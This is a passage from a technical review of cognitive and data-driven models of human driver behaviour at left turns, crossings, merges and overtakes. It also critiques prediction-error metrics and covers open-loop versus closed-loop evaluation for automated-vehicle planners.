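| β | Weight of a meter of distance against a second of time gap | 0.005 |
| θ | Critical gap, above which the evidence favors going | 6.8 |
| α | Strength of what the driver sees, relative to the noise | 0.55 |
| dW | Random noise, with a variance of 1 per second | Fixed |
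| ±B | Thresholds for going (+) and waiting (−) | ±1.3 |
| x₀ | Evidence at the start | 0.87, two thirds of the way to "go" |
| Non-decision time | Time to see the vehicle and move a foot | 0.19 s on average |

### The left turn in numbers

Suppose the waiting driver first sees the automated vehicle when it is 60 m away at 50 km/h. The drift, the rate at which the evidence changes apart from noise, is

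0.55 × (4.3 + 0.005 × 60 − 6.8) = −1.2 per second

The minus sign means that what she sees favors waiting. But she starts only 0.43 below the threshold for going, and noise typically moves the evidence by about 0.5 in a quarter of a second, so she may reach that threshold before the drift carries her away from it. If the drift s stayed constant, the probability of going would be

P(go) = (e^(−2s·x₀) − e^(2s·B)) / (e^(−2s·B) − e^(2s·B))

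which comes to 36%. The drift grows more negative as the vehicle approaches, and allowing for this lowers the figure to about 31%. If she goes, her foot presses the accelerator a little under half a second after the vehicle comes into view. If she waits, she settles on it after about 1.3 seconds.

At 40 km/h from the same distance, the time gap is 5.4 seconds and the model's probability of going rises to about 47%. People in the experiment were more sensitive to the gap than the model. A regression that Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted to the participants' decisions gives about 19% at 4.3 seconds and 63% at 5.4 seconds. Part of the mismatch comes from missing data. In 30% of the "go" decisions, people were already pressing the accelerator before they could see the vehicle, so the team had no response times for those decisions and left them out when fitting the model.

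### How the left-turn model holds up

In the 2022 experiment, 16 drivers made 1,878 left turns with an oncoming car 90, 120 or 150 m away and a time gap of 4, 5 or 6 seconds. They went ahead of the car in 47% of the turns. When the gap was longer, they were more likely to go but took longer to decide. A standard drift-diffusion model predicts faster decisions at longer gaps, because stronger evidence reaches a threshold sooner. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula explain the result with thresholds that shrink as the time gap shrinks, so that a driver with less time decides on less evidence. Simpler versions with fixed thresholds matched the drivers' choices equally well but not their decision times.

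The team then fitted the model to eight of the nine combinations of distance and time gap and used it to predict the ninth, repeating this for each combination. The predictions stayed close to the data except for response times to a car travelling at 37.5 m/s (135 km/h), an unusual speed at a city junction.

The 2024 experiment was a harder test, since the automated vehicle changed speed while people were deciding. Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the model to trials in which the vehicle held its speed, sped up for two seconds, or slowed down for two seconds. They then used it to predict responses to two maneuvers left out of the fitting: a one-second slowdown followed by a return to the original speed, and the reverse. The model correctly predicted that people would go more often after the brief slowdown. It also closely matched 19 of the experiment's 20 distributions of response times. The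 exception was for people who waited after a brief slowdown, whose decisions it predicted 0.3 to 0.4 seconds too late on average.

Because the team chose the vehicle's movements at random, the experiment showed that the slowdown itself caused the change in behavior. Engineers need this kind of causal evidence to design an interaction-aware controller.

But the details of the model vary between experiments. In the 2024 experiment, fixed thresholds worked best, and an initial bias towards going mattered far more. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that people had this bias because the instructions told them to turn left on every trial. In a third simulator study, *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) asked 17 drivers to press a button as soon as they had decided. Response times rose with both distance and time gap, and the best model again had shrinking thresholds. Its fitted values give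 a drift of about −3.5 per second for the driver in the left-turn example, so she would mostly wait. The non-decision time was 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.19 seconds in the other experiment, probably in part because pressing a button to report a decision is less automatic than pressing the accelerator.

Bontje and Zgonnikov also asked drivers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Letting evidence in the model build up for a second after the decision cut the typical error in predicting these ratings from 0.40 to 0.11 points. This suggests that evidence accumulation can help explain confidence, not only the choices and response times it was designed for.

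Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and found the same mixed results across the field. In several comparisons, accumulation models did better than models with a fixed reaction delay or a rule that triggers an action when a quantity passes a set value. But accumulation models do not consistently beat other kinds of models, and studies disagree on whether shrinking thresholds help. In most of the studies, researchers did not test their model on new data.

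### Outcomes, intentions and movement

The left-turn model leaves out how bad a crash would be, what the oncoming driver intends, and what happens after the turning driver's foot moves. Larger models add these parts.

To weigh outcomes, a model gives each possible action a value that depends on what the other road user does. The value of action a is

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × V(a, b)

where the sum covers each behavior b of the other road user. Suppose going is worth 0.6 if the oncoming vehicle slows and −0.8 if it doesn't, while waiting is worth 0. Then the driver should go only if she thinks the chance of its slowing is above 57%. Because P depends on her own action, edging forward may be worthwhile if it makes the other driver more likely to slow.

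People can infer another road user's intention from how that person moves. The 2018 model by Markkula and colleagues represents a pedestrian at a zebra crossing as several linked accumulators. One builds up evidence on whether the pedestrian can cross before the car arrives, by comparing τ with three seconds. Another builds up evidence on whether the car is yielding, using how fast τ falls and any sign that the driver has seen the pedestrian. In simulations with a car that braked from 50 km/h, about 20% of pedestrians waited until the car had stopped, as in an earlier test-track study. Almost none waited when the car signalled both awareness and an intention to yield, and more than half did when it signalled neither. Markkula and colleagues tuned the model by hand to produce patterns like these, so the match shows that the mechanism can produce them but does not test whether people work that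 way.

People can also judge what someone else intends by considering what would suit that person best. For example, an oncoming driver who would have to brake hard to yield probably won't yield.

The last step is to predict movement. People change their speed, hold it for a while and then change it again rather than adjusting it continuously, so newer models build a path from a series of short adjustments.

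### The Commotions model

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, combined all these parts in what later work calls the Commotions model. It represents a driver and a pedestrian heading for the same crossing place. At each moment, each simulated person goes through four steps:

1. Estimate the other's position and speed from a noisy view, using a Kalman filter, a method that combines each new observation with a prediction from earlier ones.
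2. Judge whether the other will pass first or second, from how the other has moved and from what would suit the other best.
3. Value each possible adjustment, including making none. Progress adds value, while high speed and hard acceleration reduce it, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
4. Add the values to running totals that fade over time, and make the adjustment whose total beats that of doing nothing by a set margin.

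The team chose five behaviors previously observed in real traffic and asked which parts of the model were needed to produce them. Two are driver behaviors: speeding up to claim priority over a pedestrian, and braking harder than necessary to stop well short of the crossing, which encourages the pedestrian to go. The other three are by pedestrians, who slow down before crossing in front of a yielding car, slow down before crossing in front of a car that isn't yielding, and often start to cross before a yielding car has stopped.

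A basic version that looked only half a second ahead produced two of these behaviors, the hesitation in front of a yielding car and the early start. Adding beliefs about the other's intention allowed some versions to hesitate in front of a car that wasn't yielding. No version with this half-second limit sped up to claim priority or stopped short. Over half a second, extra braking has almost no effect on what the pedestrian prefers to do, so the simulated driver had no reason to brake more than necessary.

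When the simulated people weighed all the future consequences of passing first or second, and considered how their own actions would change the other person's choice, both driver behaviors, stopping short and speeding up, appeared. Stopping short helped the driver because a pedestrian who crosses sooner lets the driver set off again sooner. The simulated drivers sped up less than real drivers do.

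In this version, the simulated pedestrian no longer hesitated in front of a car that wasn't yielding, but it did so again once the team added noise to what it saw. The noise made the car seem too near as often as too far. However, crossing in front of a car that is closer than it looks can be fatal, while waiting for one that is further away than it looks delays the pedestrian by a few seconds, so uncertainty makes slowing down the better choice. Adding similar noise to the values instead of perception made the pedestrian's speed change randomly, with no bias towards caution.

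The team also ran two experiments. In the first, 60 people decided when to cross between simulated cars, in 7,200 trials. When a car braked to let them cross, some went early and others only when it had nearly stopped. Only versions of the model with both the Kalman filter and evidence accumulation reproduced these two clusters. In the second experiment, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators, 1,280 times in all. Without being fitted to these data, the chosen version predicted well how the starting positions and a zebra crossing would affect who went first. This prediction is the strongest evidence for the model, because the team had used the first experiment to help choose the version.

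Before making these predictions, the team excluded model settings that tended to leave a simulated person standing still permanently. Markkula and colleagues also accept that people might produce the same behavior by following learned rules of thumb, without predicting anything, but they argue that the rules would have to be complicated to cover all five behaviors. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, have since tested how well the model predicts gap acceptance.

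### Merging through signals in motion

Two drivers merging onto a highway affect each other throughout the maneuver. In *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) objects that many driver models represent one person responding to traffic that doesn't respond back. He also objects to game-theoretic models because they assume that people constantly optimize and don't communicate.

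In his model, each driver has a plan for the next few seconds and communicates it through the car's movement. The other driver uses that movement to predict a spread of probable positions for the car, and judges the risk by combining this prediction with her own plan. She keeps to her plan until the risk passes a personal threshold, then looks for a new one that brings it down to an acceptable level. In Commotions, by contrast, a simulated person compares all the options at every step.

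Suppose two cars would reach the merging point together. The first driver's perceived risk rises above her threshold, so she brakes. The second driver sees her slow down and expects her to be further back, so his perceived risk falls and he keeps his speed. If both brake at the same moment, the perceived risk stays high for both and one of them has to change plans again.

Siebinga tested these ideas on pairs of people who each controlled a car in a simplified merge, seen from above. The drivers kept their acceleration constant for a time and then changed it in steps. Who merged first depended mostly on the cars' starting positions and speeds, and much less on differences between the drivers. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) describes the resulting model, which reproduced who went first, the gap that drivers kept,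 their speeds over time, and even the moments when both drivers made the same move. But the experiment had only two drivers at a time, and neither could steer.

### Overtaking in front of an oncoming vehicle

A driver overtaking on a two-lane road accepts or rejects a gap in oncoming traffic, as in a left turn, but she is already moving fast when she decides. *Modeling Gap Acceptance in Overtaking* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2023) used 1,758 decisions from a simulator study in which the oncoming car was 160 or 220 m away. Drivers overtook more often when the oncoming car was further away and when they were travelling faster. At higher speeds they also decided to overtake more quickly, but speed did not affect how long they took to reject a gap.

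The team compared eight versions of the drift-diffusion model against six patterns of this kind. The four versions with a fixed starting point reproduced only three of the six. Of the four whose starting point moved closer to "overtake" at higher speeds, three reproduced all six patterns and one reproduced five. In the simplest of the successful versions, a driver's speed affects her initial inclination to overtake but not how she judges the gap.

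This version has a fitted critical gap of 47, and a distance of 220 m contributes only 24 towards it. The other 23 would have to come from a time gap of 23 seconds, which requires the two cars to close at under 10 m/s. At any ordinary speed, the evidence therefore favors staying behind, and simulated drivers overtake only because of their starting inclination and noise. The version fits the data, but it implies that no driver in the study ever saw a gap that looked safe, which is hard to believe. The team fitted all drivers together, did not test the model on new data and left out the car being overtaken.

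### What a designer gains

The left-turn model has seven adjustable numbers, whereas a neural network that predicts traffic can have millions. A couple of thousand decisions are enough to estimate seven numbers, and a laboratory can collect that many in a few weeks.

Each number also has a meaning, so an engineer can compare it with what is known about people. A non-decision time near zero would be a sign of a problem with the model, because nobody can see a vehicle and move a foot instantly. Zgonnikov and colleagues rejected some versions of their 2024 model partly for this reason.

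A cognitive model can also predict behavior in situations outside its data. The 2024 model did this for maneuvers that were not in its data, but only within a narrow range of time gaps. Suppose a parked truck hides the automated vehicle until it is 1.2 seconds from the crossing point, the shortest gap at which it can still stop from 50 km/h. The drift is −3.0 per second, yet the fitted parameters still give a 7% chance that the driver pulls out. Hardly any real driver would do that, and a planner using this estimate that slows for a risk of one in ten thousand would brake for every hidden junction.

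The bad prediction comes from the model's starting point, which is biased towards going because it was fitted to people who were told to turn left and mostly faced gaps of 4.5 or 5.5 seconds. An engineer can trace the error to that number and change it, for example by letting the starting point depend on the situation, as in the overtaking model. A neural network with millions of parameters cannot be repaired this way. But the engineer has to notice the problem first, and the model's good fit to the original experiment does not reveal it.

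### What it costs

Most of these models cover one type of encounter between two road users. Markkula, He and colleagues (2023) write in *Behavioural models explaining and predicting transparent negotiations* that models built from mechanisms are easier to understand than models learned from data, but cope less well with complicated real places.

Researchers respond by extending their models. De Roodt's (2025) master's thesis, *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions*, extended Siebinga's model from merging without steering to lane changes among several cars. The simulated drivers reproduced many features of recorded highway driving, but the extension needed a new rule. Drivers in the original model change plans only when risk rises. People also change lanes just to go faster, so De Roodt added a second trigger for when the next lane looks better. The overtaking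 model also needed a new starting point. If each new scenario requires another addition, covering all of traffic will take a long time.

Most of the models also assume an attentive driver, although late and dangerous moves often come from people who aren't paying attention. Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R, which are general simulations of perception, memory and movement, can predict errors from overload and inattention. Rahmani and colleagues note that these architectures depend on hand-written rules and struggle with continuous control. Some models of emergency responses build on active inference, a theory in which people act to reduce their uncertainty.

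Cognitive models are hard to fit to driving data. A model with two thresholds has to be fitted to both the time a driver goes and the time a driver decides to wait, but traffic recordings usually show only the first. Simulators can collect both, but participants have to press buttons that real cars don't have. Most studies also pool data across drivers, so they treat lasting differences between cautious and bold people as random noise within each person.

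Pooling data across drivers may do little harm on the road, because an automated vehicle meets each driver for only a few seconds, can't identify her type, and so needs the spread across all drivers. But pooling matters for the small probabilities that a planner depends on, because a few very bold drivers produce different rare events from occasional lapses by ordinary drivers. The 2022 study fitted a model to each of its 16 drivers separately and captured the response times of all of them, though not all of their choices equally well. Bontje and colleagues recommend hierarchical methods, which estimate individuals and the population together.

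At every time step, a simulated person in Commotions estimates the value of each possible adjustment for each possible behavior of the other road user. Because the model contains noise, an engineer has to run it many times to get a probability. A vehicle that replans ten times a second around a dozen drivers may not have time for this much computation.

Predicting a single choice between two options takes little computation. Software can solve the drift-diffusion equation for the entire distribution at once, or an engineer can compute a table of probabilities in advance for the vehicle to look up. Larger models can be run off the vehicle to generate examples of rare situations for training a faster network. Mohammad and colleagues suggest using cognitive models to support training where data are scarce. The network would also learn any mistakes in the cognitive model.

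The modeller has to decide whether drivers accumulate evidence, weigh outcomes or respond to risk, and different choices can fit the data equally well. Bontje and Zgonnikov tried a model in which evidence for going and evidence for waiting build up separately and race each other. It fitted drivers' decisions slightly better than the single-accumulator model, but it had ten adjustable parameters instead of seven.

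The best way to test a cognitive model's mechanisms is to remove parts, see which behaviors disappear, and test what remains on an experiment that played no role in choosing it, as Markkula and colleagues did with Commotions. This can rule out mechanisms that are too simple, but it can't show that people use the surviving mechanism. An engineer who wants to predict what the waiting driver will do may not need to know that, as long as the model is used only in conditions where its predictions have held.

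## What do prediction error scores miss?

Researchers usually rank prediction models by the distance between the predicted path and the path the driver took, a score that is quick to compute and easy to compare. But designers need to know whether a vehicle that acts on the predictions will do the right thing, and a model with a small average error can still be wrong about the one driver decision that affects the vehicle.

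### How the scores work

Let yₜ be a driver's actual position at time step t, ŷₜ the predicted position and T the number of steps. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖yₜ − ŷₜ‖

FDE = ‖y_T − ŷ_T‖

Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared distance between predicted and actual positions, so a few large errors raise it more than they would raise a plain average.

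For a model that predicts K paths, usually six, the best-of-several error counts only the closest:

minADE = the smallest ADE among the K paths

and minFDE does the same for the final position. Miss rate is the share of road users for whom every path ends too far away:

miss rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ mᵢ

where N is the number of road users, and mᵢ is 1 if none of the K paths for road user i ends within a set tolerance and 0 otherwise. Waymo's benchmark widens the tolerance for faster road users and later times. It also computes mean average precision separately for eight kinds of motion, including left turns and standing still, so rare left turns count as much as common straight driving.

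### A lower error and the wrong decision

In the left-turn example, suppose the waiting driver hesitates for one second and then pulls out, accelerating at 2 m/s². Model A predicts that she stays where she is. Model B predicts that she pulls out with the right acceleration, but one second too early. For simplicity, the table treats her path as a straight line.

| Time | Actual distance moved (m) | Model A: she waits (m) | Model B: she goes at once (m) |
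|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 s | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 s | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 s | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| **ADE** | | **3.5** | **4.0** |
| **FDE** | | **9** | **7** |

Model A has the lower average error (ADE), but a vehicle relying on it would plan for an empty lane, while one relying on model B would plan for a car crossing in front of it. Model B has the lower final error (FDE) only because the test lasts four seconds. If the test lasted three seconds, model A would score better on both, with an ADE of 1.7 m against 3.0 m and an FDE of 4 m against 5 m. A car that has just set off is still close to where it was waiting, so predicting that the driver waits produces little error at first. With a tolerance of 2 m, both models miss at four seconds, so the miss rate doesn't distinguish them.

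Best-of-several error, such as minADE, doesn't depend on the probability a model gives each path. If one of a model's six paths matches the driver's turn exactly, its minADE is zero whether the model gave that path a probability of 90% or 0.001%. The planner would slow down at 90% but hold its speed at 0.001%.

Baniodeh and colleagues also report an average error that weights each path by its probability, but this score rewards overconfidence. Suppose 30 of 100 drivers turn and 70 wait, and the two paths are 3.5 m apart on average. A model that correctly assigns turning a 30% probability has an error of 0.7 × 3.5 m when a driver turns and 0.3 × 3.5 m when a driver waits, which averages 1.47 m. A model that assigns waiting a 100% probability averages only 1.05 m.

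### Calibration

To measure calibration, engineers sort predictions into groups with similar probabilities and compare each group's average prediction with what happened:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_b − f_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total number of predictions, p_b is the group's average predicted probability, and f_b is the share of the group's cases in which the event occurred.

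Calibration error works poorly for rare events. If ten of 10,000 waiting drivers (0.1%) pull out too late for the vehicle to stop, a model that gives every driver a 1% probability of doing so has a calibration error of 0.009. A model that gives every driver a 0.001% probability has an error of about 0.001, roughly nine times smaller. But if the vehicle slows whenever the predicted risk exceeds 0.01%, it will slow for all ten with the first model and for none with the second. For rare events, designers need to look at the ratio of predicted to observed frequency instead of the difference.

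Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that gives every waiting driver the same 0.1% is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't distinguish a driver who is edging forward from one who is parked.

Another common score, negative log-likelihood, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. For the 10,000 drivers, it is 0.0079 for a model that gives 0.1%, 0.0115 for one that gives 0.001%, and 0.0146 for one that gives 1%. Lower is better, so the correct model scores best, but the model that underestimates the danger a hundredfold scores better than the one that overestimates it tenfold.

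### Examining models as if they were people

Average error scores also don't show which parts of human driving a model has learned. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) looked for regularities in recordings of human drivers, then checked whether three models' predictions contained the same ones.

The recordings came from NGSIM, a US dataset of highway traffic, and covered US 101 and the more congested Interstate 80. Each model received three seconds of movement and predicted the next five. CSP-LSTM is a neural network that uses the recent paths of a driver and the surrounding vehicles. IPBT generates candidate paths from the map, weighs them with neural networks and revises them where vehicles would collide. BIP-KM infers which goal, such as changing lanes, best explains a driver's recent movement, and does not account for other vehicles.

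CSP-LSTM had the lowest RMSE at every time step. After five seconds, its RMSE was 4.5 m, compared with 5.6 m for IPBT and 6.2 m for BIP-KM.

The simplest pattern was that when one of two merging vehicles would clearly reach the merging point first, it nearly always went first. All three models reproduced this almost perfectly, as did BIP-KM, which ignores other vehicles. The pattern therefore follows mostly from speed and distance, and reproducing it is weak evidence that a model represents interaction.

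The models did worse at predicting courtesy toward merging drivers. On US 101, drivers on the highway changed lanes more often when they and a merging vehicle would have arrived within a second of each other. The difference was clear five seconds before the merge, and none of the models reproduced it. CSP-LSTM, the most accurate model by RMSE, predicted the fewest lane changes around merges on both highways. Most drivers stay in their lane, so a model can keep its average error low by rarely predicting lane changes.

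Drivers on US 101 also moved to a faster lane more often when they were closing in on the car ahead. CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced much of this pattern, while IPBT predicted lane changes at a steady rate. On Interstate 80, all three matched the human pattern only when predicting one second ahead. Srinivasan and colleagues counted how often a predicted vehicle came within 0.3 m of another. Human drivers rarely came that close, but the models' predictions did so more often on both highways.

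Some of this evidence is weak. The courtesy result rests on one significant difference (p = 0.037) among ten comparisons, five time windows on each of two highways. If people's lane changes had nothing to do with merging vehicles, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result that strong about 30% of the time. The team also used only each model's most likely path, so a model that gave a courtesy lane change a 40% chance would count as not predicting it. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, so they could not make room for a predicted lane change as real drivers might. The finding that the models came too close to other vehicles is stronger because it held in both merging and ordinary highway driving.

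### Checking the maneuver, then the execution

In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) turned this kind of examination into a procedure. They give the example of a predicted path that drifts slightly too far sideways and hits a car in the next lane. The prediction may be close to the real path even though it includes a crash that no driver would choose.

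Their workflow has three steps:

1. Choose recordings of real traffic, preferably made without the drivers' knowledge, and extract every scene of one type, such as all left lane changes. Hand-picking scenes would remove the variety that the test needs.
2. Check whether the model chooses the same maneuver as the human driver did. Collisions and leaving the road count as failures.
3. For the remaining cases, compare how the model and the human carry out the maneuver, using measures from research on human driving, such as time to collision.

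How much difference is acceptable depends on the controller that will use the model. Siebinga and colleagues suggest feeding the controller predictions that are wrong by a chosen maximum amount and checking whether it still drives safely.

They tried the workflow on a driver model from a published interaction-aware controller. The model uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward, which is a weighted sum of four terms: keeping a preferred speed, staying near a lane's center, staying on the road and avoiding other vehicles.

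Siebinga and colleagues tested the method on 5,581 single lane changes to the left from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. They excluded changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward had no term for that rule. They inferred a separate set of weights from each lane change. The method failed in 2,302 cases (41%), usually because the best explanation of the driving seemed to be that the driver *disliked* the preferred speed.

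That left 3,279 simulated drivers. Each one started in the scene its weights came from and was given the exact future paths of the surrounding vehicles, which made the test as easy as possible.

| What the simulated driver did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

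In successful lane changes, the simulated drivers behaved broadly like people, closing in on the car ahead and then moving over, but they moved over later. At the moment of the lane change, people were on average 1.05 seconds behind the car ahead, and the simulated drivers 0.85 seconds. The average inverse time to collision, which rises as a crash gets nearer, was 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the model, equivalent to times to collision of about five and two seconds. When the simulated drivers stayed in their lane, they tailgated, whereas people drift back and forth around a preferred distance.

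Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the term for avoiding other vehicles. It penalizes being close to another car, even if the two aren't getting closer. A person who changes lanes into a normal gap enters the penalized area, and the method can account for this only by giving collision avoidance a low weight for that person. With that weight, the simulated driver has no reason to change lanes and runs into the car ahead.

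The simulated drivers also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, too short for overtaking to show any benefit, so a longer horizon might have improved the results. Siebinga and colleagues expect that more data per driver would help only slightly, because the problem is the form of the reward. They also did not connect the model to a controller, so they could not say how dangerous its mistakes would be. A controller might speed up beside a driver who the model wrongly predicted would stay in lane, or keep far back from drivers who it predicted would cut in too closely.

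### From recordings to driving

All these tests are open-loop, meaning that the software compares the model's predictions with a recording and the predictions don't affect what happens next. In closed-loop testing, a planner uses the predictions to drive a simulated vehicle, and in the more realistic versions other road users react to that vehicle.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran eight predictors with two planners in a simulator. One planner was simple and looked only a short time ahead. The other, DESPOT, allowed for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. They measured driving performance by averaging scores for safety, speed and comfort, over 50 scenarios for each pairing of predictor and planner.

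Predictors' average error on recorded data had no significant relationship with driving performance. With DESPOT, one of the two planners, larger errors tended to go with better driving. Error measured during driving, however, was strongly related to performance with both planners.

Prediction error can be a poor guide to driving performance because a predictor changes the situations it has to predict. A predictor that makes the vehicle timid leads other drivers to pull out in front of it, while one that makes it bold leads them to brake. A recording contains only the scenes that followed from what the recording vehicle did. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch between error and driving performance to this effect with the simple planner, and 70% with DESPOT.

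Computing time explains part of the rest. In one experiment, the simulator either ran in real time or gave the DESPOT planner 30 times as long to compute.

| Predictor | Time per prediction (s) | Driving performance, real time | Driving performance, 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN, a network that uses the map | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.742 |
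| Nearest neighbors (copies similar past paths) | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.692 |

When the planner had to run in real time, slow predictors left it too little time to search for a good plan. With more planning time, the LSTM went from performing worse than the constant-velocity predictor to performing slightly better. The simulator's motion model controlled the other road users, so these results show which predictors suit that simulated traffic, and real drivers may behave differently.

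The planner matters too. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested several predictors with two planners in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, a large set of real driving logs. One planner used only the most likely path for each road user. The other kept a separate plan for each of several predicted paths and delayed choosing between them.

Wayformer, the network with the smallest open-loop error, did not get the best score with either planner. With the single-path planner, it scored 0.654 out of 1, while a basic physics-based predictor tied for the best score among the real predictors at 0.697. With the multi-path planner, the physics-based predictor came last at 0.748 and Wayformer scored 0.837. A version of another network, MTR, with 86% of its parameters removed scored best at 0.850. The full-size MTR scored 0.818, although its open-loop error was slightly smaller.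 Bouzidi and colleagues found that the multi-path planner coped well with average errors of up to about 1.3 m.

Even with perfect predictions, copied from the recordings, the single-path planner collided in six of the 50 scenes and the multi-path planner in one. Better predictions could not have prevented those collisions. The sample is small, though, and the gap between the full-size and the reduced MTR is only four collisions against one. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements, so they never braked for the automated vehicle.

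The studies differ on whether driving is worse when predictions jump between futures from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues found that such jumps were associated with worse driving for the single-path planner, which has to change its plan each time. Tran and colleagues found little connection for either of their planners.

Open-loop scores can also fail for a vehicle's own planned path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems tested both ways. Across seven systems, distance from the human driver's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving performance. Smaller errors tended to go with better driving, but with seven systems a correlation that weak could easily be chance. An open-loop score that combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress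 had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 and collisions alone 0.45, partly because the closed-loop test penalized slow driving and the systems' collision scores were all close to perfect.

Closed-loop scores also miss some failures. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read other vehicles' future positions from the internal activations of driving networks. Networks that drove well overall often formed these predictions too late when a collision was near. When the team corrected a mistaken prediction inside a network, the network planned a safer path. The networks also drove worse when other vehicles disappeared, which should have made driving easier, so they seem to have relied on those vehicles in ways unrelated to avoiding them. Reporting collisions and distance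 errors separately for every half second, as *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) does, shows more than a single driving score.

### Weighting errors by risk

A one-meter prediction error can be harmless or fatal. If a model predicts that the waiting driver will stop a meter further back than she does, the error doesn't matter when her bumper stops half a meter outside the automated vehicle's lane. But when it stops half a meter inside, the model predicts a clear lane and the vehicle drives into her.

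*Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that prediction errors are larger in dangerous scenes. In ordinary scenes from Waymo's data, the best of six paths predicted by the model MTR had an average error of 0.52 m. After MTR was retrained on dangerous scenes that people drove in a simulator, that error was 1.94 m in such scenes, and the miss rate was 36%, up from 12% in the ordinary scenes. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so danger doesn't explain all of the increase.

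Developers have tried several ways to build risk into a score. Tran and colleagues describe one that compares the plan a vehicle would make from the predictions with the plan it would make if it knew the true future. Another gives more weight to road users who make the vehicle react more strongly. Both use recordings, so neither captures how the vehicle's behavior changes the scene.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, let the scene decide what to reward. A neural network estimates the probability P that a scene is critical, and the score is

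score = P × spread + (1 − P) × accuracy

where spread measures how widely the predicted paths fan out, and accuracy is the average displacement error with its sign reversed. In simple scenes the score rewards accuracy, and in critical ones it rewards covering many possible futures. Across 9,059 scenes and three learned predictors, lower displacement error went with *worse* driving, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.42. The new score had correlations between 0.18 and 0.27 with driving performance. That is in the right direction, but it accounts for at most 7% of the variation.

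The spread term also does not measure whether the extra paths are plausible. A predictor could raise its score in critical scenes by predicting widely scattered paths, and a vehicle that planned around all of them would brake constantly.

A more direct approach is to score the decision that a prediction leads to. In the left-turn example, a small delay has a penalty of c and a collision has a penalty of 10,000c. Where one driver in a thousand pulls out too late, a model that estimates one in a hundred makes the vehicle slow every time, and the penalty is c per encounter. A model that estimates one in a hundred thousand makes the vehicle hold its speed, and the average penalty is 0.001 × 10,000c = 10c. The cautious model's penalty is ten times lower, although its calibration error and log-likelihood are worse. At a junction where the true rate is one in a hundred thousand, holding speed has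 an average penalty of only 0.1c. A model that estimates one in a thousand there makes the vehicle slow, so its penalty is c, ten times that of an accurate model.

This score depends on the penalties chosen for bad outcomes and on the planner's rule for using the probabilities. Two companies that chose different penalties could rank the same models differently, and a public benchmark would have to choose one set for everyone.

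### The case for simple scores

Calculating displacement error requires no simulator, planner or agreed penalty for a collision, and anyone with the same recordings gets the same result. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note that closed-loop tests can take hours per model and vary from run to run. These tests also depend on simulated drivers, whose realism is in question, whereas recordings contain what real people did.

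Simple scores also work well when little else changes. When Baniodeh and colleagues scaled up a single design, closed-loop failures fell along with displacement error. Before comparing the models, they adjusted each one's preference for making progress so that all of them drove about equally assertively, which removed one reason why the two measures can rank models differently. A team improving its own model can therefore use displacement error as a daily guide, provided that it re-tunes the planner and occasionally checks the result in closed loop. Even between designs, large differences in error can correspond to differences in driving. Mozaffari, Alipour Sormoli and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Prediction with Observations of Variable-Length for Motion Planning*, found that a learned predictor with smaller errors than a constant-velocity model also made highway merges safer, smoother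 and more efficient in dense traffic.

Some failures that look like faults of the score come from the choice of scenes. MTR's fourfold increase in error on dangerous scenes shows up in displacement error when it is computed separately for those scenes. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that single-number scores make models easy to compare, and propose adding behavioral tests rather than replacing the scores. But a difference of a few centimeters on a leaderboard gives a designer little reason to prefer one model over another.

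## Which kind of model predicts better?

Researchers have mostly tested data-driven and cognitive models in separate studies, using different data and metrics. The most direct comparison is a 2023 case study by Schumann and colleagues. They adapted Commotions, the cognitive model of two road users who each estimate what the other will do, to make predictions, and compared it with a neural network and a simple statistical formula on the same situations. Commotions had smaller path errors on typical cases, while the network was usually at least as good at predicting whether a driver would go.

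### A common test for gap acceptance

A year earlier, *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios* (Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov, 2022) introduced the testing program that the case study uses. The program treats left turns, roundabout entries and lane changes as one problem, in which a car has the right of way and a second driver can move into its path before or after it passes. People drive both cars in the road recordings, and the car with the right of way stands in for the automated vehicle.

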